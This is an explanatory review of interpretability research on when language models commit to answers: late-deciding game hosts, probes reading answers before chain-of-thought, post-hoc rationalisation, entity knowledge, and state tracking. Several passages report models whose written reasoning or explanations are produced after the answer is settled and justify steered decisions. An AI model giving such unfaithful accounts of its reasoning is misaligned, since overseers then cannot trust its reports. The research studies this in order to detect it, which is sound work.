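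Models' explanations of their choices can mislead in the same way. After a number had been sampled, the models gave reasons that fitted it. If the context had supplied both a choice and a reason from the start, they gave the supplied reason. A model's account of why it chose 7 is therefore weak evidence that it had the reason, or had settled on 7, before the number was sampled. Similarly, a model's account of what it thought about an election before the user raised the subject is weak evidence that it had that view at the time.

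### A host that decides late

Kocakir and Ugurdag use the game Bulls-and-Cows to show that a host without a secret number can still give consistent answers. Normally, the host picks one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

An honest host picks one of the possible numbers at random before the game. A late-deciding host instead waits for each guess, picks a random number that fits all its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it.

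Suppose the first answer leaves 3,864 numbers possible, the second leaves 186 and the third leaves 3. An honest host gives this series of answers only if it started with one of the last three numbers, which has a probability of 3/27,216. For the late-deciding host, the probability is

(3,864 / 27,216) × (186 / 3,864) × (3 / 186) = 3 / 27,216

The middle terms cancel in the same way for any sequence of guesses and answers. Each possible game therefore has the same probability with either host, so nobody can tell the hosts apart from their answers. In simulations, a player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

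A player may still have reason to care which kind of host they are playing against. Another host without a secret could always give the answer that rules out the fewest remaining numbers. It would never contradict itself either, but in the simulations it made games 41% longer.

Real assistants are much less consistent. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, and its answers contradicted each other by the seventh turn in every game. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted most or all of its answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number.

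Five games on one account are a small sample, and scoring mistakes could have caused some contradictions even if ChatGPT had chosen a number. In the simulations, a host that takes its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games.

Branching the conversation can expose a Hangman host that chooses its word late, even if it plays perfectly. Baldelli and colleagues stopped games after four turns and copied each conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of five others they asked about a different candidate word that fit the board. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. A host that decides late cannot coordinate its replies, because no branch contains the text of another.

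The four models passed 2–12% of the time when they saw only the public conversation. Keeping their private reasoning from turn to turn raised this to 82–98%, and the best system with short private notes reached 100%. Memory software designed to retrieve facts from past conversations did not help. In a simulation for medical students, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the pass rates without private notes were 2–26%.

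Passing this test doesn't prove that the model made a choice either. A model with a strong enough bias towards one word could name it in every branch, just as GPT-4o favoured 7.

For users who can't branch a conversation, Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having ordinary software choose the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the software publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the number combined with a random string. At the end, it reveals the number and the string so the user can check that they produce the same fingerprint.

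### A verdict that settles before the model writes it

If two runs have the same tokens so far, the model cannot have made different unwritten choices in them. But it can have reached a conclusion it hasn't yet written, if those tokens determine that conclusion. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier research in which models chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. A model could similarly work out the answer to a question before writing it.

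Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this delay in Qwen3-4B, a small model. They asked whether the sum of four numbers was even and required a five-line reply that ended with the verdict. At every token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the probability the model would give to the words for "yes" if they came next. If δ is 2, "yes" has 88% of the probability shared between the two answers. If δ is −2, "no" has 88%.

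They counted the model as committed from the first token where δ reached at least 2 in favor of the eventual answer, provided the other answer never became more likely after that. Suppose δ is 0.5 at token 10, −1 at token 20 and 2.5 at token 26, and then stays positive until the model writes "yes" at token 43. The model counts as committed at token 26, so the lead is 17 tokens.

The average lead was about 17 tokens for the original task, 20 with different prompt wording and 31 for a task that compared two sums. Prompts that made the verdict easier to locate gave shorter but still positive leads. The measure follows the model's eventual answer, even when it is wrong. In eight cases where Qwen3-4B got the comparison wrong, the lead for the wrong answer averaged 19 tokens.

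Stopping the model at each token and then letting it finish would not have shown when the answer was settled. Zhang and colleagues had turned sampling off, so the model would have written the same remaining text every time. The answer would have appeared settled at the first token, even if the model still had all the arithmetic to do.

The lead doesn't show that the remaining text was useless. It can also be identified only afterwards, because a later reversal would mean that the answer hadn't been settled. And the text may make the verdict obvious before the word "yes" appears. For example, if an earlier line gives the sum as 24, a reader already knows that it is even.

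### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They used three methods to predict a model's final answer from only the beginning of its reasoning:

- a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far
- a prompt that made the model answer immediately
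- a second language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it had reached an answer

On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the second model could not identify the answer until later. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability over 90% before the reasoning began, and this barely changed afterward. Yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

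On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the second model gained accuracy during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

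When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and halved the number of tokens. So even on hard questions, the model wrote much of its text after the probe could predict its answer.

Some of the reasoning on MMLU did change the answer. In a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, then switched when the model wrote about a difference in Python 3. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization about half as often in replies where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045).

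How early the probe became accurate also depended on the model's size. In a relative of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. In the full model, with 671 billion weights, it was accurate almost immediately. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have more of the relevant knowledge in their weights.

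An early reading doesn't show that the answer was stored in the weights. The question and the options come before the reasoning, so the model may have assembled its answer while processing them. Forced answering has a similar limit, since the model may work out the answer in response to the prompt that forces it.

### When the reasoning produces the answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared tasks on which written reasoning helps by different amounts. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning. They scored each probe by its AUC, which for yes-or-no answers is the same as the concordance in Smolin and Wilder's study, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

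| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easier to read beforehand when the model needed to reason less. In the other four models, probe scores on logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. Their activations contained some indication of the answer, but these models seem to have done much of the reasoning while writing.

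To test whether the early answers had any effect, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model reasoned. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random direction. The written reasoning could change to match. For example, one model, pushed towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he was a basketball player. But in a model trained to reason at length, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

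Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision from the model's activations before the first token of reasoning. Altering the activations changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

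An answer that probes can read this early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning of five models with a version containing a mistake, each model switched its answer on the anachronism task more than half the time, even though probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Commitment in these studies therefore means only that the answer is settled if the model goes on to write its usual reasoning.

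*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a clearer case of a decision that forms during reasoning. Its model had to decide whether to intervene or do nothing. Before the reasoning, a probe scored 0.664 at predicting the decision, hardly better than the 0.631 from the prompt text alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976, with most of the rise near the end of the reasoning. When the model had to decide without reasoning first, a probe at the same position in the prompt scored 0.997.

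### Probes that read the next word

That last score may partly reflect how soon the decision comes. If a model answers without reasoning, the activations just before the answer have to help produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows that this can make an answer look settled when a probe has only detected the next word.

Researchers gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the activations at the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

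The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. On these puzzles, the reasoning appears to have produced the answer. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing when it had to answer immediately, but got 51% right after writing out its reasoning.

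The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B reasoning about MMLU questions, where a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. That fits the early answers Boppana and colleagues found on the same kind of question. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they cannot tell which change caused the reversal.

Timing tests can also go wrong by probing the model after it has already written its answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a small model that had to end its replies to logic questions with a line giving the final answer. In 56% of the replies with a usable answer, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe on the text just above the line would often have been reading an answer already stated in the reply.

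Kirin therefore ran another test on the first 48 tokens of replies that had not stated an answer by that point. A probe could partly predict whether the eventual answer would be correct, with a score of 0.758. A language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible words did about as well, which means much of that information was already in the text.

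## Activation studies: what is present before the question

In the timing tests, the models had already read the question, so they could have worked out even an early answer in response to it. A stricter test examines the activations at a name or passage that comes before any question, because those activations cannot depend on a later question.

Most of these experiments use the names of places and people, because models learn many facts about them and researchers can check those facts against a reference work. The researchers give the model only a name, such as "Texas", and record the activations at its last token, the first point where the model has the whole name. They then train a probe to predict a fact about Texas, such as its area, from those activations.

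### How a model recalls a fact about a name

The best-known account of factual recall comes from experiments that Geva and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by".

In the first step, enrichment, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. To see what this vector contained, the researchers converted it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. Nearly half did in the middle and upper layers. The share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's input vectors before any layer had processed them. The model therefore adds most of these associations as it reads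 the name. Most of them come from the small networks that work on each position separately. Switching these networks off in GPT-2's early layers cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position, before information from the name does. Blocking attention from the final position to the words outside the name lowered the probability of the correct completion by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the name.

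Attention then extracts the answer from the name. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's answer was the top-scoring token in attention's contribution to the final position in at least one layer. In the name's own vector, the same token ranked about 1,000th on average, out of roughly 50,000. The vector therefore contained information that helped produce "Apple" without ranking "Apple" near the top. In about 30% of these extractions, the weights of an attention head (one of several units that carry out attention in each layer) also linked the name to the answer. So the model may draw on its weights once when it reads the name and again after it reads the relation.

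Later work found a similar but not identical process in newer models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models gather a name's tokens into the last one, and later heads move the relevant attributes to the final position. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models by corrupting the subject's name and restoring one component's activations at a time. The early position-wise networks mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The four models the paper describes in detail are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

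### Facts that are not attached to the name

A model can memorize a fact without being able to retrieve it from a name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

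When the training text had one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly.

Probes suggested that the model trained on single biographies had learned to produce the employer from the sentences before it, while the model given varied training had learned to associate the employer with the person. In the first model, a probe placed just after the person's name identified the employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The employer became readable only just before it appeared in the text, once the model had processed the birthplace, university and subject. In the second model, the same probe was right nearly 100% of the time.

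So a fact can be in the weights even when it isn't found in the activations at a person's name. The first model had stored a text naming the employer, but no answer that the question "Who did she work for?" could retrieve. Real training data usually mentions well-known people in many different ways, so facts about them are more likely to be attached to their names than facts about someone who has only a single page.

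### Recognizing a name

Activations at a subject's name also show roughly how much the model can recall about that subject. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave six models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name. They trained a probe to predict what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly, then tested it on new subjects, with about five questions for each.

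The probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58–0.68, accounting for about 34–46% of the variation in accuracy. The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most, accounting for no more than about 10%. Similar probes predicted how much of a model's biography of a person would be accurate, with correlations of 0.66–0.77 in the two models tested. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the predicted scores for those subjects rose.

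This probe predicts a model's average accuracy, not its individual answers, so a high score for Napoleon doesn't show who the model would name as his father. Gottesman and Geva only read the activations, so the model might not use this information.

Ferrando and colleagues examined models' activations and also changed them. They split the activations into many separate features and looked for ones that distinguished names the models could recall facts about from names they could not. One feature was active for "LeBron James" and for the film "12 Angry Men", and another for the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". The features were active even without a question, in sentences such as "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men".

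Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model decline to answer almost every time, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a related account from 2025, in which declining is the default and features for recognized names suppress it.

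This is good evidence that a model classifies a name before it gets a question, and that the classification affects what it does next. But the same classification applies to every question about LeBron James, from his birthplace to the name of his first school, so it can lead the model to attempt a question when it does not have the answer.

### Dates, places and quantities

Numbers are closer to the estimates people ask models for. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works of art and news headlines. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

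For the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion weights), R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, and 0.36 for places within New York City. Putting a request for the fact before the name changed R² little or not at all. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that training leads a model to compute, at each name, information that might help it predict the text that follows.

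Other experiments found that a probe could recover most of the information from an entity's name alone, and that adding a question helped somewhat. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, compared a bare name ("Texas") with a question containing it ("What is the area of Texas?"). With the question, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values rose from 0.736 to 0.818 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.728 to 0.766 in Qwen2.5-32B.

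However, a probe trained to predict one quantity may be detecting another. In Takagi and colleagues' study, a probe trained on the year someone started work predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. Similarly, a researcher could think they had found a model's estimate of a city's area when they had mostly found its estimate of the city's population.

#### How much of this is an estimate?

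Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler explanation, that these probes succeed because of which words tend to appear near each other. The test used static vectors, which an algorithm computes once from a large body of text, so each word has the same vector in every sentence. A place name's vector might be close to those of words for local languages and diseases, which would help a probe locate the place.

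| What the probe reads | R² for places (latitude / longitude) | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector of the Wikipedia subject | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B's activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The second row has an advantage because the vector already belongs to the right subject, whereas a language model has to work out which "Springfield" or "John Adams" a name refers to. Models can often do this, according to *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), which scored five of them between 0.66 and 0.9 on how well their activations separate different subjects and group mentions of the same one.

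The errors are large even where R² is high. The people in the dataset lived across almost 3,000 years, so putting someone in the right century is enough for an R² near 1. Within a century, no set of vectors predicted the order of people's deaths much better than chance. Llama 2 did somewhat better than the static vectors at locating places within a country, but most of its advantage came from identifying the right country.

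A probe can also learn geography from its own training data. If activations at "Lyon" indicate only that it is in France, a probe trained on other French towns can learn where France is and place Lyon near the middle. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data. The probe's error more than doubled but stayed well below the error expected by chance. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probes for both Llama 2 and the static vectors did worse than guessing the average location.

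*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why such information is easy to read. How often two place names or two dates appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are. The paper proves that word vectors trained on text with this pattern form maps and timelines, and finds similar arrangements in larger language models.

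A model that can answer "1791" when asked when Mozart died must have that date in its weights, even if a probe at his name is off by decades. As with "Apple", the exact answer may become available only once the question specifies the relation. The probes show that something like "eighteenth-century Austrian" is present at the name, which helps with many questions but precisely answers few of them.

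### When activations predict better than the model answers

Sometimes a probe is more accurate than the model's own reply. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked models for statistics about regions and companies, and compared the replies with estimates from a linear probe trained on the true figures for other regions or companies. The replies were at least as accurate as the probe for common statistics such as population, but the probe ranked places much more accurately on less common ones, such as the share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Llama 3 8B's replies for these less common statistics clustered around a few values.

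The main version of this probe read the end of a prompt such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", so the model already had the question. A version that read only the name was less accurate for regions, but about as accurate for most company statistics.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on true figures that were not in the model's prompt. It could have learned, for example, that overdue mortgages are more common in poorer counties, and then read each county's wealth from the activations. In that case, the model represented the county's wealth, and the probe supplied the link between wealth and overdue mortgages.

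Buckmann and colleagues also trained a probe on all the statistics but one and tested it on that one. The probe was usually less accurate than the model's replies, though it should have worked well if the activations contained finished estimates in a common format. They then added the model's replies about the missing statistic to the training data, but no true figures for it. This probe beat the replies by 7.2 percentage points on average. The activations therefore contained useful information that the replies did not fully reflect, but this need not have been a better estimate. If a model's replies are 1% for one county and 3% for a very similar one, a probe fitted to both will predict about 2% for each, and averaging out errors in this way can improve accuracy.

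Reasoning gives a model a chance to combine relevant information itself. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ assembled its answer in writing, considering the national rate, the county's economic problems and damage from Hurricane Sandy. QwQ did much better than Qwen 2.5 on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was weakest, but it was not consistently better overall. A probe on Qwen 2.5's activations still beat both models on most statistics.

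#### Recognizing an answer the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that three models had encoded but did not state. They collected 1,000 replies to each of about 1,700 questions, then trained a probe to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher.

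Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs, including their replies when asked whether a proposed answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. Luck could explain some of these cases when the list is short. In the Volvo example, random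 scores would put both correct answers first one time in 15.

The probe read activations from a text that contained both the question and the proposed answer, so these results are about recognition after the question is asked. The models seem to have a gap between recall and recognition, much as a person who cannot recall an actor's name may recognize it immediately when someone says it. The fact must be in the weights in some form, but the activations before the question need not contain it.

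A model might fail to use a fact it has encoded, and one reason is the order of its layers. *Before the Word* (2026) describes experiments by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where someone was born. The models identified the intermediate item (here, the country) in early layers and took the second step in later ones. Copying a later vector back into an earlier layer, so that more layers could work on it, corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

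### Evaluations formed while reading a passage

A model could form a judgment as it reads a longer passage, like the on-line judgments that Hastie and Park studied in people. Gurnee and Tegmark found a small sign of this in news headlines. Their probe predicted a headline's date better from a full stop added after it than from its last word, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole sentence at the full stop.

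Barenholtz discusses two 2026 studies of more evaluative judgments. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations predicted which emotion a character in a story was feeling, even though the story's writer was told not to name it. Tagliabue and colleagues found that activations in 25 open models distinguished descriptions of pain from similar sentences without it. The pain sentences ended with "I feel:", which already prompts the model for a feeling, so the emotion study is the better example of an evaluation formed without a request.

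Static word vectors reproduced much of both results. The average of all the word vectors in a story identified the right emotion from a list of twelve in 41–51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The original stories were not public, so another model wrote new ones from the same instructions. A story about grief may mention a funeral and an empty chair, and those words are associated with grief whether or not a model has judged how the character feels.

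Both studies also have evidence that static vectors cannot explain. Changing the activations changed the models' behaviour, and Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios in which one quantity varied while the wording stayed nearly the same. Varying the quantity would barely change an average of word vectors, so when the activations shift in the right direction, the model has done more than collect associated words.

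### Telling an estimate from its ingredients

Suppose a model's activations at "Mozart" contain the year he died. A researcher could label thousands of historical figures by whether they died after the fall of the Bastille in 1789, and train a probe on the activations at their names. The probe would only need to learn where 1789 falls in the model's representation of years. It could then classify Mozart correctly even if the model had never compared the two dates. The same activations would support a probe for 1788, another for 1790 and so on, and it is implausible that the model makes a separate comparison for each year whenever it processes his name.

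Forecasts are harder still, because there may be no true values to train on. A researcher could test whether a model has an estimate of Istanbul's earthquake risk at the word "Istanbul" by training a probe on the model's own later answers about other cities. But if the question is always the same, only the city's name varies, so the answers must depend on information that the name brings in. A successful probe might show only that cities in the same region get similar answers.

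The passage about Alder Mill allows a better test, because a researcher can vary the number of past floods and the height of the embankment separately. They could write many versions that differ only in the number of floods, and train a probe on the activations at "metre" to predict the forecast the model gives later. They could then test the probe on versions that differ only in the height of the embankment. If the activations contain just a flood count and a height, a probe trained on the count should not respond to the height. If they contain an estimate of the risk, the probe's prediction should fall as the embankment gets higher. A prediction that stayed the same would be inconclusive, since the probe might have learned to read the count even though an estimate was also present. If the prediction did fall, the researcher would still need a patching experiment to show that the model uses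 the estimate when someone asks about the risk.

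## Activation studies: what appears after the question

Researchers have run a simpler version of the Alder Mill test, using passages about objects that move between boxes. The text determines what every box contains, so a model could track the contents of all the boxes as it processes the passage. Or it could use the relevant sentences to work out what one box contains only after a question names that box.

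### Tracking objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a passage in which Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 holds a peach, Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, and four more boxes hold one object each. The passage then gives instructions to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model should complete with the peach, the watch and the apple.

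If the model keeps a running record, its activations at the final "the" should show where every object is, whichever box the question is about. If it assembles the answer late, they should show only what is in the box in question. To test these possibilities, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on those activations. For each of 100 objects, one probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, if any, and another predicted whether it was in the box named in the question.

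In CodeLlama-13B, the first set of probes was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the passage, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A third set identified which objects the passage had mentioned, so the model still had some information about the other objects, but it was not organized by box. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

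These figures exaggerate the difference. Choosing among eight possibilities is harder than answering yes or no. Most objects are also outside the named box, so a probe can score well by usually answering no. If a passage mentions nine objects and two are in the box, a probe that always answers no is right 78% of the time. The final "the" comes after the question, so the model could have kept a running record earlier in the text.

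Tang and colleagues ran a further test that deals with most of these problems. They trained yes-or-no probes at the box number in each instruction, before the question. In CodeLlama, these probes detected 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of their detections were correct. Probes at the final "the", after the question had named the box, detected 63% of the objects, and 57% of their detections were correct. The early probes did somewhat better in Llama, at 51% and 15%. Most of the readable information about a box's contents therefore appeared only after the question named the box. However, the early probes read only the last layer, where a model is mainly preparing to predict the next word, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

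Once it has the question, the model seems to collect the relevant objects from all over the passage at once. If it instead worked through the instructions in order, using one layer after another, the lower layers at the final "the" should show what Box 1 contained at the start, and higher layers should show what it contained after each change. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

### Objects that stay removed

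Gathering everything at the end is harder when an instruction removes an object, because the object's name is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the activations in a removal instruction mark the object as removed, both at the object's name and at the box number. CodeLlama listed the object again when they erased this mark at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box number. So after an instruction that removes the jar from Box 2, the model relies on something like "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is gone from Box 2".

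In the original passages this makes no difference, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other kinds of passage, and wrote 300 examples of each.

| Passage | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B wrongly drops the object | Llama 3.1 70B wrongly drops the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still holds the hat | 84% | 49% |
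| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. | Box 0 holds the peach | 62% | 1% |

The first kind is the least convincing, since a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. But the mark does seem to cause the errors. When the researchers erased it in examples the models had got wrong, the object came back in 59–74% of cases of the first two kinds. It came back in only 24% of CodeLlama's errors of the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of two instructions right.

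A model with an accurate running record would have removed the pill from Box 0 as it read the instruction and left Box 3 unchanged. Assembling an answer late doesn't have to produce these errors, which come from the shortcut CodeLlama learned for combining the instructions. The activations at the box number contained information about which box the object had been removed from, but CodeLlama did not use it, and it became harder to read in longer passages.

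CodeLlama is also poor at the task. When one instruction affected the named box, it listed exactly the right contents 13% of the time, even when boxes that ended up empty are excluded. Llama was right 91% of the time when the prompt included two worked examples, but 29% of the time without examples, which is how the researchers probed it. A model that does the task well might keep a better record of what each box contains.

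### Models that keep a running record

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave BART and T5 descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. No question named a particular beaker. A linear probe on the models' activations at the words that first described a beaker could often predict its final contents. With T5, the probe was exactly right for 75.5% of beakers, while assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7%.

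The models also used this information. The researchers took a text in which someone empties the first beaker and replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from a text in which someone empties the second beaker. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75% of the next instructions T5 wrote were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

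Part of the explanation is that BART and T5 process the input text using context from both directions, so the vector for "the second beaker" can reflect a later instruction that empties that beaker. In models like CodeLlama and current chat assistants, later text cannot change the vector for an earlier word. These models would have to store the beaker's updated contents later in the text, such as at the instruction that changed them.

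Training also differed. Li and colleagues had further trained the models to predict the next instruction in texts of this kind. That instruction could involve any beaker, so keeping track of all of them was useful. But T5 reached 74.1% without this training, so the training cannot explain the whole result.

The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' probe recovered the contents of every beaker correctly in only 14.3% of T5's texts. A probe that is right about each of seven beakers 75.5% of the time will be right about all seven 14% of the time, if its errors are independent. The model's record of the scene can therefore be good enough to beat a simple guess about most beakers and still be far from complete.

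Stronger evidence of a running record comes from models trained to report the state after every step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models this way on sequences of instructions for rearranging a set of objects. The activations at each instruction came to contain the arrangement at that point. Yet even these models seemed to combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on through the layers, rather than update the arrangement one instruction at a time. Combining eight rearrangements this way takes three rounds, instead of the seven needed to add them one by one.

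So a model can learn to have the current state ready at every point if its training rewards that. Training on ordinary text rewards it less consistently, since a writer who mentions seven boxes may never return to most of them. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The instructions in their passages name each object, so a model can find the answer by looking back for the right names, but the final order after a series of rearrangements isn't written anywhere.

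### What a probe can miss or add

When a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A more powerful probe could find it, but could also compute the answer on its own.

Both problems appear in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026). Liu used short stories in which people walk between rooms, picking up and putting down objects. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, a reader has to infer that the football is in the garden too. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence located the objects correctly 42% of the time.

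Liu then built a decoder that predicted where each person was and who held each object, and modelled how these changed from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule combined the two, placing each object with its holder or, if nobody held it, where it was last put down. This decoder was right 98.1% of the time, which might suggest that the linear probe had missed an almost perfect record of where the objects were.

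But the decoder did just as well without the language model's processing. It was right 98.5% of the time when Liu gave it only the input vectors for the words in each sentence, before any layer had combined them, so it was tracking the objects itself. Neither the linear probe's low score nor the decoder's high score therefore shows whether Qwen had a record. Changing the activations and observing the answers, as Li, Nye and Andreas did with the beakers, gives better evidence.

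### What Anna believes and what is true

A passage can also contain two answers to almost the same question. Suppose a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what color it actually is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models with 7 to 14 billion weights distinguish these answers.

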